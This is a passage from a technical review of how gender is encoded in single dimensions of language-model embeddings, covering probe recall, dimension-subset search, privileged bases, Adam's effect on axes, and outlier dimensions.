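The maximum reported female recall of 0.74 suggests that the model has no dimension that clearly marks a subset of male words, which is one form diffuse male information could take. If a dimension were high for 40% of male examples and near zero for all other examples, 4,798 female examples and 3,102 male ones would be near zero, so the probe would label that region female. Female recall would be 100% and male recall 40%. A dimension that specifically marks some male words would therefore have high female recall, unless it marked fewer than about 7% of the male examples. Individual dimensions could still exceed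 0.74 if that figure is a cluster average. If male information is diffuse, it probably consists of small shifts on many dimensions, but a symmetric weak dimension would also show a small shift.

The quickest check is to plot each dimension's male recall against its female recall. If class size is responsible, the dimensions with the highest male recall will have the lowest female recall, and their two recalls will add up to little more than 100%. A dimension that marks only some female words would also have male recall near 100%, but its female recall would be clearly higher than in those dimensions.

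Refitting the probes with equal total weight on each class would be more decisive. If the difference between average male and female recall disappears, it came from class size. If it remains, the next step is to select dimensions whose AUC exceeds that from shuffled labels, and compare female and male recall at the same false-positive rate. Consistently higher female recall would support a marked female signal. Klein and colleagues report none of these checks, so their results do not yet favour either explanation. Both could also be true, since the choice of cut-off could exaggerate a real default.

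### Better inputs for clustering

Clustering on both recalls together would be better than clustering on either alone. A useless dimension has a male recall of 100% and a female recall of 0%, while one that marks 40% of female examples has recalls of 100% and 40%. Male recall alone puts these two in the same group. Female recall alone groups the second with a weak symmetric dimension, whose recalls might be 70% and 37%. Using both separates all three, but the result still depends on the cut-off. The AUC and the two recalls at a fixed false-positive rate avoid this dependence.

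Clustering each dimension's scores over all checkpoints would group dimensions that become informative at the same time. This could show whether the Dutch model goes through phases like those of the LSTM. Recall is a risky input because an SVM's female recall jumps from 0 to 37% as the separation rises from 0.15 to 0.2. The jump would look like the sudden emergence of female information, even though the best possible accuracy rises by only about one percentage point. The AUC would change smoothly over the same range.

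None of these scores can identify duplicates, since two dimensions can have identical scores but make mistakes on different words. Finding them requires the correlations between dimensions. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, 2020) used these correlations to cluster all 9,984 units in BERT's thirteen layers, counting the input layer. They recorded each unit's values on about 44,000 words and defined the distance between two units as 1 − |r|, where r is their correlation. The absolute value matters because a unit that is always high when another is low carries the same information. They then merged units into clusters, starting with the closest, and kept one random unit from each cluster.

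With this method they could discard 85% of the units without reducing average accuracy on a range of language tasks. The figure does not apply directly to the 768 dimensions of a single layer, because some of the redundancy is between neighbouring layers. But the result makes duplication a plausible reason why removing dimension 211 reduced the Dutch classifier's performance so little.

For gender, the correlations should be computed after subtracting the female mean from the female values and the male mean from the male ones. Otherwise, two good gender dimensions will correlate just because both separate the classes. If each has a separation of 1.48 (77% accuracy) and they are independent within each class, their overall correlation is still

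(δ²/4)/(1 + δ²/4) = 0.35.

These dimensions are not duplicates, since using both raises accuracy to 85%.

### Choosing and testing the number of clusters

A common way to choose the number of clusters, k, is to plot the sum of squared distances against k and look for an "elbow", where the curve flattens. Schubert argues against this because the curve looks similar for data with and without clusters, and the apparent elbow depends on how the axes are scaled. When single numbers are spread evenly over a range, splitting the range into k equal intervals reduces the sum to 1/k² of its original value. Thirty clusters would therefore reduce it to 1/900 even if the recalls were evenly spread and had no groups.

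Other criteria for choosing the number of clusters include the variance ratio criterion, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, and the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. Schubert tested both on evenly spread data, allowing up to ten clusters, and got nine clusters with the variance ratio criterion and four with the silhouette score. A corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra clusters, gave one. An analysis of recall should allow for a single cluster, because the dimensions may range from weak to strong without forming distinct groups.

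Another option is to add a fixed penalty λ for each cluster. Grønlund and colleagues also give an exact method for this. In the example with twelve recalls, the lowest sums of squares for two, three, four and five clusters are about 2,000, 318, 108 and 52. A penalty of 300 per cluster gives three clusters, and a penalty of 100 gives four. This replaces the choice of k with the choice of λ, but λ has a clear meaning as the amount by which a new cluster must reduce the sum to be worth adding.

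A stability test checks whether similar data produce the same groups. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the general procedure, which is to make many altered versions of the data, cluster each one, and measure how much the groupings disagree. Disagreement tends to grow with the number of clusters, k, even in data without clusters, so such data must serve as a baseline. *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability* (2016) also corrects for differences in cluster size, and reports that this helps most when k is large. Stability does not prove that the groups are real. In one of von Luxburg's examples, K-means reliably finds two clusters where there are three, because two of the three are close together.

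A natural way to test whether the recall clusters are stable is to resample the word pairs, recompute all 768 recalls and cluster them again. Thirty clusters would probably fail this test. If the occurrences of each word mostly fall on the same side of the cut-off, recall based on 31 words has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, about three times the width of an average cluster. Many dimensions would then change clusters with each resample. A scatter plot of the 768 pairs of recalls would show the asymmetry without requiring a choice of k, and shading each point by its AUC would show which dimensions are informative.

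## Searching for sets of dimensions instead of single ones

A scan of single dimensions can miss gender information that two dimensions carry jointly. Suppose dimension x₁ equals gender (+1 for male words, −1 for female words) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3, and dimension x₂ equals the same noise without the gender. The class means of x₁ are 2 apart, so its separation is 2/3 and its best cut-off is right about 63% of the time. On its own, x₂ has no gender information and scores 50%. A scan would therefore rank x₁ low and x₂ among the useless dimensions. But x₁ − x₂ is exactly gender, so a classifier that uses both dimensions can make no mistakes.

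Combining the two dimensions can help even when their noise only partly matches. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with correlation r within each class, and x₂ has the same mean in both classes, their best weighted sum has a separation of δ₁/√(1 − r²), where δ₁ is the separation of x₁ alone.

| Correlation r | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 50% | 65% |
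| 0.9 | 63% | 50% | 78% |
| 0.99 | 63% | 50% | 99% |

At a correlation of 0.9, this unpromising pair does slightly better than dimension 211, the best single dimension in the Dutch BERT.

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic probing, which aims to identify the dimensions that encode a property, from extrinsic probing, which tests only whether a classifier can recover the property from the embedding. The paper treats intrinsic probing as a search for the set of up to k dimensions whose probe gives the highest probability to the correct labels of held-out words.

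### The number of possible sets

An embedding with 768 dimensions has 2⁷⁶⁸ (about 10²³¹) subsets of dimensions, which is too many to test. Testing only small sets soon becomes impractical too, since there are 294,528 pairs, 75 million triples and about 2.2 trillion sets of five. Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly.

Testing all the pairs is feasible, since it would take about eight hours at a tenth of a second per probe. But the best of so many scores is inflated more by chance. If only the 62 Dutch words count as independent examples, the best of 294,528 independent noise scores would average about 79% on held-out words, compared with about 70% for the best of 768. Pairs that share a dimension are not independent, so the real figure would be lower than 79%, but a pair would still have to score clearly higher than dimension 211 to be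 convincing.

Greedy selection requires less computation. It picks the best single dimension, then repeatedly adds the dimension that improves the score most. Choosing 50 dimensions this way takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, report that retraining a probe for every candidate set took several hours for one property of English. That would be acceptable for gender in one Dutch model, but not for dozens of languages and properties.

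Greedy selection finds x₁ and x₂ if x₁ scores highest on its own, but it can miss such pairs. If the noise had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 3, x₁ alone would score 51%. The search would then pick any dimension that scored 55% over x₁, and x₂ becomes useful only once x₁ is in the set.

### Ways to rank and select dimensions

A full linear probe assigns a weight to every dimension, so the simplest approach is to rank the dimensions by the size of their weights. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues did this in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), using logistic regression on the internal units of LSTM translation and language models. They found that open-ended categories such as verbs and locations were spread over many more units than small, closed ones such as determiners (*the*).

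The ranking depends on how training penalises large weights. Dalvi and colleagues added λ₁Σ|wⱼ| + λ₂Σwⱼ² to the loss, a penalty known as the elastic net. The first term pushes many weights to exactly zero, which makes the important dimensions stand out. The second spreads weight over correlated dimensions. If two dimensions are identical and need a total weight of 1, the first term is the same whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, but the second is smaller for the even split. The penalties they chose lowered accuracy on English part-of-speech tagging only from 94.0% to 93.4%.

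Ranking by weight finds both dimensions in the opening example, because x₁ − x₂ gives them weights of equal size. It works less well when dimensions are duplicated. If dimension 211 had nine exact copies, an even split would give each of the ten a tenth of the weight, and all of them might rank below a weaker dimension without copies. The weights also depend on scale, since a dimension whose values are divided by ten needs ten times the weight to have the same effect. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore prefer to select dimensions by how well a probe performs with them.

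To do so without retraining, they use a probe that assumes each class follows a multivariate normal distribution. Training estimates the mean of every dimension and the covariance of every pair, separately for each class. For a smaller set of dimensions, the researcher simply keeps the means and covariances that belong to it and ignores the rest. With f_F and f_M as the resulting densities and p_F and p_M as the class shares, the probability that a word with values x is male is

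p_M f_M(x) / (p_M f_M(x) + p_F f_F(x)).

A single round of training is therefore enough to score all 37,175 candidate sets in a greedy search.

This probe is not linear, because each class has its own covariances. Even with one dimension, it can use two cut-offs instead of one. In the earlier example with two female clusters, where a linear SVM scored 50%, the Gaussian probe would classify every word correctly because it would fit a much larger variance to the female values. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of the Dutch SVMs.

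It also has far more parameters to estimate. With 768 dimensions, each class has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues stabilise the estimates with a prior that pulls the covariances towards zero, and they exclude any value of a property with fewer than 100 different words in the training, validation or test data. The Dutch list would be excluded under this rule because it has only 31 words per gender in total.

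The latent-variable probe of Stańczak and colleagues does not assume normality. It is usually a linear classifier, trained on a different random selection of dimensions at each step with all other dimensions set to zero, so it learns one set of weights that works reasonably well for any subset. The simpler of its two versions includes each dimension independently with its own probability, which is also adjusted during training. The other version first draws the size of the set, then its members.

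Across 29 combinations of language and grammatical property, both versions generally recovered more information from a given set of dimensions than the Gaussian probe or an ordinary linear probe with all other dimensions set to zero. The linear probe may have done worse because it learned its weights with all 768 dimensions present and depended on some of those set to zero.

The difference between class means can also rank dimensions for a set, but it ignores how they combine. In the opening example, the class means of x₂ are equal, so x₂ ranks last. The top-ranked dimensions may also repeat the same signal. Five dimensions that are each 77% accurate, with correlations of 0.9 within each class, reach only about 78% together. Combining one of them with an independent dimension that is 65% accurate gives 80%.

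A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights, so a one-dimensional probe is the case k = 1. Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models. They used units inside the network's layers, and these units are more likely than embedding dimensions to have individual meanings. They compared several ways of choosing the units, retraining the classifier each time. The table gives each method's running time and its average F1 score on test data for the best layer.

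| How the units were chosen | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 8 units | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Weights of a full probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

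Apart from random choice, the full probe's weights are the worst way to choose a single unit, but they are the best way to choose a set of eight. This would be expected if the weights reflect the units' combined effect. The differences are small, though, and the difference of means does nearly as well and takes much less time.

The optimal search uses an algorithm that can prove that no other set of k units gives the SVM a lower loss. Gurnee and colleagues applied it only to the 50 units with the largest difference of means and stopped it after a minute, often before it had finished. This filter would have excluded a unit like x₂, whose class means are equal, so the comparison cannot show how often such units matter.

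For longer searches, they started with many units, kept those with the largest weights, retrained the probe on them and repeated the process. Karwa and Singh used a similar elimination procedure to reduce BERT's dimensions to 20.

### How many dimensions a property needs

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied their Gaussian probe to 36 languages, using sentences annotated for properties such as tense, number, case and gender. They compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions captured a reasonable amount of the information about a property, compared with about 10 of fastText's 300. The proportions are closer than the counts, at 4.6% for BERT and 3.3% for fastText.

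The researchers also measured what fraction of the uncertainty about a label each set removes. Two fastText dimensions removed 31% on average, about twice as much as two BERT dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the gap was only 5 percentage points. BERT's information is therefore more spread out, but most of it is still in a small part of the embedding. Using the full vector gave little or no improvement in accuracy over the best 50 dimensions.

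With 50 dimensions, fastText did better than BERT on most properties, but BERT did better on animacy, number and grammatical gender. The surrounding words often reveal a word's grammatical gender, for instance through the form of an article, and only BERT's vectors depend on those words. This may explain BERT's advantage on gender, but the result is only weak evidence about how BERT separates *mother* from *father*.

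All these figures depend on the assumption that the values are normally distributed, which is often wrong. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describe two fastText dimensions that are informative about number in Portuguese, but their probe did not favour them because the values are far from normal. For some properties, the measured information fell as the set grew, although adding a dimension cannot remove information. For each set, they therefore report the best result from any smaller set within it, as a lower bound on the information present. A better probe might find more information, or the same amount in fewer dimensions.

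The result also seems to conflict with Hernandez and Andreas's finding that part of speech needed more than half of BERT's dimensions. But they looked for a set almost as accurate as the full embedding, whereas 35 is the number of dimensions beyond which further ones add little. Part of speech also has many more labels than number or tense.

Karwa and Singh counted how many dimensions of a sentence embedding logistic regression needed to reach 95% of its accuracy with the full embedding. They made each embedding by averaging the vectors of all the words in the sentence, then ranked the dimensions by a combination of three scores and added them one at a time. They did this for BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet, a model related to BERT.

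| Contrast between the sentences | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" or "could be" | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Opposite meaning ("passed" or "failed") | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Present or past tense | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| With or without an intensifier | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| "the" or "a" | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Active or passive | 30 | 1 | 263 |

The same contrast can be localised in one model and distributed in another. Separating active from passive sentences, for example, requires one dimension in GPT-2 and 263 in MPNet. It is therefore risky to generalise from one model's gender dimensions to another's. Some of the single GPT-2 dimensions may also respond to something simpler than the intended contrast, such as sentence length. Passive sentences are usually longer than active ones, and "could be" is longer than "is", so a dimension that reflects length would separate both pairs.

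The closest comparison for gender is van der Wal's figure of up to 10% of the dimensions in two English Transformers. Gurnee and colleagues also found individual Pythia units that respond to a person's gender. They used names from the Wikidata database and took only the surname vectors, so that the probe could not just learn which first names are female. The model had already processed the first name before the surname, so the units may respond to gender inferred from it.

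Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, used the latent-variable probe to select the 50 most informative dimensions for each property in 43 languages. They split the data so that forms of the same word never appeared in both the training and test sets. For gender, the selected dimensions overlapped more than chance would explain in only 15% of language pairs in multilingual BERT, and in 32% in the base version of XLM-R, another multilingual model.

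The selected dimensions might differ between languages because multilingual BERT stores gender differently in each one, or because of the search method. A copy of an already selected dimension adds no information, so greedy selection may pick one copy in Spanish and another in French. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) found that the overlap between languages depends strongly on how dimensions are ranked. When they ranked dimensions by the difference of class means, the top 100 for grammatical number in Spanish and French had 70 in common, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian probe's rankings rarely agreed across languages. If many dimensions are near-duplicates, the number of dimensions needed is more informative than which ones a search selects.

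### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Researchers often use the same probe to rank the dimensions and to test the top ones. Antverg and Belinkov point out that the resulting accuracy reflects the quality of both the ranking and the classifier. To separate the two, they paired a linear and a Gaussian classifier with each of seven rankings. Three rankings came from the linear probe's weights, the Gaussian probe's greedy selection and the difference between class means. Three more were the same rankings in reverse, and the last was random.

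They tested these combinations in 156 configurations, each with one language, one property and one layer of multilingual BERT, using sets of up to 150 dimensions. In almost half of the configurations, every normal ranking did better than the random one and every reversed ranking did worse, as expected.

The other configurations show why accuracy alone is misleading. In some, once the set was large enough, the Gaussian classifier with random or low-ranked dimensions beat the linear classifier with its own highest-ranked ones. In others, the Gaussian classifier sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common label, and the linear classifier beat it even when the linear classifier's ranking was random or reversed. Anyone who compared only the two complete methods would have attributed the difference to the rankings rather than the classifiers.

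Memorisation explains part of the Gaussian probe's success. Once the sets of dimensions reached a certain size, its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's in every configuration, so more of its accuracy could come from recognising individual words. It did unusually well in most part-of-speech configurations, where a few common words such as pronouns and determiners make up much of the data and memorising them helps a great deal. Its failures occurred where few or no informative dimensions were normally distributed.

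It is fairer to compare rankings using the same classifier. For small sets, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own, but for larger sets it did better with its own. This fits the results of Gurnee and colleagues, where the weights of a full probe were a poor guide for choosing one unit but a good guide for choosing eight. Ranking by the difference of class means usually came third, although it did best in most tests of which dimensions multilingual BERT uses.

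The top 100 dimensions in the three rankings always overlapped by more than the 1.7 dimensions expected by chance. A dimension that several methods select is a stronger candidate than one that only a particular probe selects, so it would be worth checking whether dimension 211 also ranks high by the weights of the full Dutch SVM.

### When a single-dimension scan is enough

Scanning single dimensions is enough when a probe on one dimension is nearly as accurate as a probe on all of them. In the English LSTM, the probe on the gender unit was only about 3 points less accurate, so a larger set could add little. A scan is also enough for following one known dimension through training or choosing a few candidates for further tests.

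If the best dimension scores far below the full classifier, as in the Dutch BERT, a scan of single dimensions cannot show how many the classifier needs. Suppose the aim is 95% of the full classifier's 92% accuracy, or about 87%. If all 768 dimensions were independent and equally informative, reaching that accuracy would take about 510 of them. If dimension 211 and the next four were independent and as good as assumed earlier, those five would be enough. The single-dimension scores cannot distinguish between these extremes because they do not show how the dimensions are correlated.

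A greedy search with the same linear SVM would narrow the range considerably. The researcher should compare the set it finds with random sets of the same size, since random dimensions can also do fairly well together. If the set is good, the researcher can remove it and search again. If the second set is nearly as good, the first was sufficient but not necessary. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated search because a sparse probe can leave out important units that duplicate others.

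A set of dimensions that works well can still combine narrower signals. Gurnee and colleagues found separate units for different kinds of athletes, which a probe could add up to identify athletes in general. Likewise, a set found for Dutch might combine one dimension for family words with another for titles. Plotting each dimension's values by word would show this.

The main obstacle in the Dutch case is the small number of words. With five folds, each probe trains on about 50 words. If each word had one vector, a linear classifier with 49 dimensions could fit any assignment of labels to those words perfectly, and one with 24 dimensions could fit about half of all possible assignments. Accuracy on the training words would be almost meaningless for sets of this size. The search would need separate groups of words for fitting, choosing dimensions and final scoring, which leaves only about 20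 words for each. A reliable search would need a list of several hundred words.

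## Whether a single dimension is a meaningful unit

A dimension's score, and the number of dimensions a probe needs, depend on the embedding's axes as well as the information it contains. Two models could place words at exactly the same distances from one another but have differently rotated axes. A scan might then find a clear gender dimension in one model and none in the other.

### The same information on rotated axes

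Suppose model A encodes gender in dimension 1 and rank in dimension 2. Model B has the same vectors rotated by 45 degrees, so its dimension 1 is (A₁ + A₂)/√2 and its dimension 2 is (A₂ − A₁)/√2. Model B's values are the first two columns of the earlier toy table.

| Word | A, dimension 1 | A, dimension 2 | B, dimension 1 | B, dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3 | 1 |
| father | −1.4 | 2.8 | 1 | 3 |
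| queen | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6 | 4 |
| king | −1.4 | 7.1 | 4 | 6 |
| Accuracy of the best cut-off | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Model A has a perfect gender dimension, and model B has two mediocre ones. A linear probe on both dimensions classifies all four words correctly in either model. Any rotation preserves a linear probe's accuracy in this way, because rotating the probe's weights along with the vectors leaves every score unchanged. The length of the weight vector also stays the same, so the SVM's penalty on large weights does too. Whether information is localised therefore depends on the axes as well as the information. Unlike a count of directions, the earlier estimate that about 35 of BERT's dimensions capture most of a typical property also depends on the axes.

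A probe on dimension 211 of the Dutch BERT classified gender correctly about 77% of the time. This is evidence that the model's axes are special only if arbitrary axes would do worse. Let δ be the distance between the class means along the gender direction, in standard deviations. If the vectors vary equally in every direction within each class, a dimension at an angle θ to the gender direction has a separation of δ cos θ. The full Dutch classifier's 92% accuracy corresponds to δ = 2.81. With 768 randomly oriented axes, a typical dimension would then have a separation of about 0.1 and an accuracy of 52%, and the best would reach only about 57%.

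But real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. Let D be the distance between the female and male means, and S² the within-class variance summed over all dimensions. If the variation is still spread over a fair number of directions, the best of 768 randomly oriented dimensions has a separation of about 3.4 × D/S. A score of 77% requires a separation of 1.48, so D/S must be about 0.44. Gender then accounts for roughly 5% of the total variance, which is not much for a list made up entirely of gendered words. Dimension 211 could therefore score 77% even if the axes were arbitrary.

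Arbitrary axes would also explain why removing dimension 211 affected the classifier so little. The best of 768 random axes typically accounts for only about 1.5% of the squared length of the gender direction, so removing it would barely change accuracy. In the English LSTM, however, gender information is aligned with an axis, since removing the gender unit lowered accuracy from 93% to below 90%.

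### When axes are special

Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis if something about the model or its training makes those axes different from rotated ones. The clearest example is the neurons in a layer, which are units whose values the network passes separately through a nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to about (1.4, 0), apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. Because the result depends on which axes the function is applied to, training can favour particular axes.

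Even a privileged basis does not guarantee that each unit has a single meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that neurons often respond to several unrelated features.

There is less reason to expect the residual stream, the vector that a Transformer passes from layer to layer, to favour any axes. Each layer first multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, then multiplies its result by another matrix before adding it back. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes how to rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. The method multiplies the input embeddings and everything the layers add by a rotation matrix Q, and multiplies the matrices that receive the vector by Q's inverse, Qᵀ. A vector x becomes xQ and a receiving matrix W becomes QᵀW, so their product is still xQQᵀW = xW.

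Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained language model whose normalisation they had made independent of the axes. The rotations changed its loss far less than training it from a different random starting point did.

The English LSTM is different, which may help to explain its gender unit. Van der Wal and colleagues also used its input embeddings to score the next word. Each score is the dot product of a word's embedding and the LSTM's hidden state, so each embedding dimension always multiplies the same hidden unit. Because an LSTM computes its hidden units with functions that act on each one separately, the embedding has a privileged basis too. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the standard BERT design also has such a function shortly before the final dot product, yet van der Wal's thesis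 found no dominant gender unit in the input embeddings of an English BERT.

### Layer normalisation and Adam

Two common parts of a Transformer and its training treat each dimension separately. One is layer normalisation, which keeps a vector's values in a stable range. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each dimension by its own learned gain and adds a learned offset. In models such as Pythia, each layer normalises a copy of the residual stream, and the gains can be absorbed into the next weight matrix. Standard BERT normalises the stream itself, including after the last layer, so the 768 numbers that Klein and colleagues probed have already been multiplied by their gains.

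These gains limit how freely one could rotate BERT's vectors, but they do not directly change how well a dimension separates gender. A gain of 3 triples both the distance between the class means and the spread within each class, so the separation δ stays the same.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether layer normalisation makes the axes special. If each feature has a random direction, it adds a little to every dimension, and the numbers in a vector look like draws from a normal distribution. They checked this with kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, which is 3 for a normal distribution. In a model with 200 million parameters, kurtosis was far higher, but randomly rotating the same vectors brought it almost exactly to 3, so the axes were special. The extreme values remained when they replaced layer normalisation with a version that has a single gain for all dimensions, so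 layer normalisation was not the cause. The result may not carry over to BERT, which normalises in a different place.

Elhage and colleagues next trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It learned as well as the ordinary model, but the extreme values now appeared on the axes used by the layers' weights rather than those of the stream. The model evidently did not need special axes, but something in the training of the weights produced them anyway. They suspected that the optimiser, Adam, was the cause but did not prove it.

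Adam, the usual method for adjusting the weights of a Transformer, follows a path that depends on the choice of axes. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Adam also divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, gradient descent moves the first three times as far as the second, but Adam's first step moves both equally. If the axes were rotated so that the whole gradient lay along one of them, Adam would move in the same direction as gradient descent.

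For the blog post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent. With Adam, kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the value for a normal distribution. With gradient descent, it stayed close to that value throughout, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis in that model, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a BERT model.

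*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) found the same dependence inside a Transformer's attention. Singh rotated the attention weights in copies of a model, without changing the function the copies computed, and then trained them. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56%.

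Adam's reliance on the existing axes can even speed up training. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trained GPT-2 16% more slowly when they randomly rotated the space of all the model's weights. But other axes can work better. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, trained models about 1.3 times as fast as with a standard version of Adam by choosing new axes for the updates as training went on. How well features line up with single dimensions may therefore change as laboratories adopt other optimisers, although Gong and colleagues note that developers who switch often keep Adam-style updates for the embeddings.

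None of this gives a particular dimension number a special role. Adam can favour the axes as a group, but Singh shows that reordering the dimensions, or reversing the sign of some of them, makes no difference to how Adam trains a model.

### Different training runs have different axes

The numbering of the dimensions is arbitrary because the initial weights come from the same distribution for every dimension and training treats all dimensions alike. If someone retrained the Dutch model from a new random start, dimension 211 would have a 1 in 768 chance of again being the best for gender.

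A second training run might still have an equally good gender dimension at a different index. Whether to expect one depends on how the axes of the two runs are related. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examines this in nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small English model with 512 dimensions. The versions differ only in the random seed used in training. McCann ran all nine on the same text and compared the first with each of the others at seven points in the network, 56 comparisons in all. For each comparison, McCann computed the rotation R that brought the second model's vectors as close as possible to the first model's.

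| Relation between the two models | Distance of R from no rotation | Distance of R from the nearest renumbering |
|---|---|---|
| Same axes, same numbering | 0 | 0 |
| Same axes, different numbering | about 32 | 0 |
| Same axes, different numbering, half the signs reversed | about 32 | about 23 |
| Random rotation | 32.0 | about 29.6 |
| Measured average | 31.99 | 29.6 |

The distance in the table is the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of two matrices. The expected distance between a random rotation in d dimensions and the identity matrix (no rotation) is about √(2d), which is 32 for 512 dimensions. The best renumbering of the dimensions brought the models only about 7% closer, as much as the same search would achieve with a random matrix. A finer test based on the eigenvalues of R also found no difference from random rotations.

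The rotations captured some structure the models share. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks vectors down into many separate features, on one model and applied it to the others. Its reconstructions explained 85% to 99% of the variance with the rotation, but without it they were worse at most points inside the network than always guessing the average vector. The match was still incomplete, as the activity of individual features had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 between the two models after rotation.

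Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, reports a similar result for GPT-2-sized models, which have 768 dimensions, like BERT. After aligning the output directions of two models trained from different seeds, he found that the directions they used for concepts were about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. He also inserted 13 different fixed rotations into the middle of such models, and all the models trained to about the same quality.

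These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that Adam favours the existing axes. If most features were aligned with single dimensions, the models would differ mainly in the order and signs of their dimensions. The likely explanation is that Adam aligns a few dimensions strongly, which is enough to raise the kurtosis, but leaves most information spread over many dimensions.

A gender unit could be one of those few. If each of two models had one dimension for exactly the same feature, the match would reduce the distance from the nearest renumbering by only about 0.03, too little to notice in McCann's figures. His result therefore makes a gender dimension in a second run less likely but does not rule it out. The three LSTMs of van der Wal and colleagues would be a useful comparison, but the paper reports only average accuracies, not which unit was dominant in each model.

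Axes can also drift within a run. McCann compared one layer of a Pythia model after 2% of its training with the same layer in the finished model and found a rotation with a distance of 16.8, about half the distance between separate runs. Such drift makes it harder to interpret a fixed dimension across checkpoints. If dimension 211 becomes more accurate, the model could have learned more about gender, or the gender direction could have turned towards that axis. Comparing its accuracy with the full classifier's at each checkpoint helps to distinguish these explanations, because a rotation would not affect the full classifier.

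Some differences between training runs can't be explained by a rotation of the axes. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) measured bias in BERT's predictions, which rotating the model would not change, and found that the scores for professions were only weakly correlated between seeds.

### Outlier dimensions

In many Transformers, a few dimensions vary far more than the rest. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, call a dimension an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. They attribute these outliers to uneven word frequency, because common words have much larger values on them than rare words do.

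They fine-tuned eight models on five binary classification tasks, then tried to do each task with a single threshold on the highest-variance dimension. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of the full model for GPT-2 and BERT.

| Task | GPT-2, complete | GPT-2, one dimension | BERT, complete | BERT, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review favourable? | 91.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 77.6% |
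| Does a sentence answer a question? | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.1% | 69.7% |
| Does one text imply another? | 61.6% | 59.7% | 61.0% | 55.6% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 78.9% | 74.1% | 84.8% | 76.0% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 89.4% | 86.9% | 90.1% | 68.3% |

One dimension was nearly enough for most tasks in GPT-2 but not in BERT. The choice of dimension partly explains this difference. BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension did almost as well as the full model on the question-answering task.

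Dimensions with higher variance tended to do better across the full set. This may be partly because Rudman and colleagues tried cut-offs in fixed steps of 0.5. The highest variance of any BERT dimension was 4.87, so an ordinary dimension has a standard deviation below 1, and steps of 0.5 could easily miss its best cut-off.

The results provide little evidence about how gender is represented in a model that has not been fine-tuned to predict it. Fine-tuning makes the difference between the two gender labels a major source of variation in the vectors. If that difference accounted for half the total variance, D/S would be 2, and by the earlier calculation the best of 768 randomly oriented dimensions would predict gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A single dimension that predicts gender very well in a fine-tuned model is therefore not evidence that the model's axes are special.

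Rudman and colleagues also found that the same outlier dimensions recurred across tasks and random seeds. The seeds affected only the fine-tuning, and every run started from the same trained model, so this does not contradict the 1-in-768 argument. DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, also has BERT's four most common outliers.

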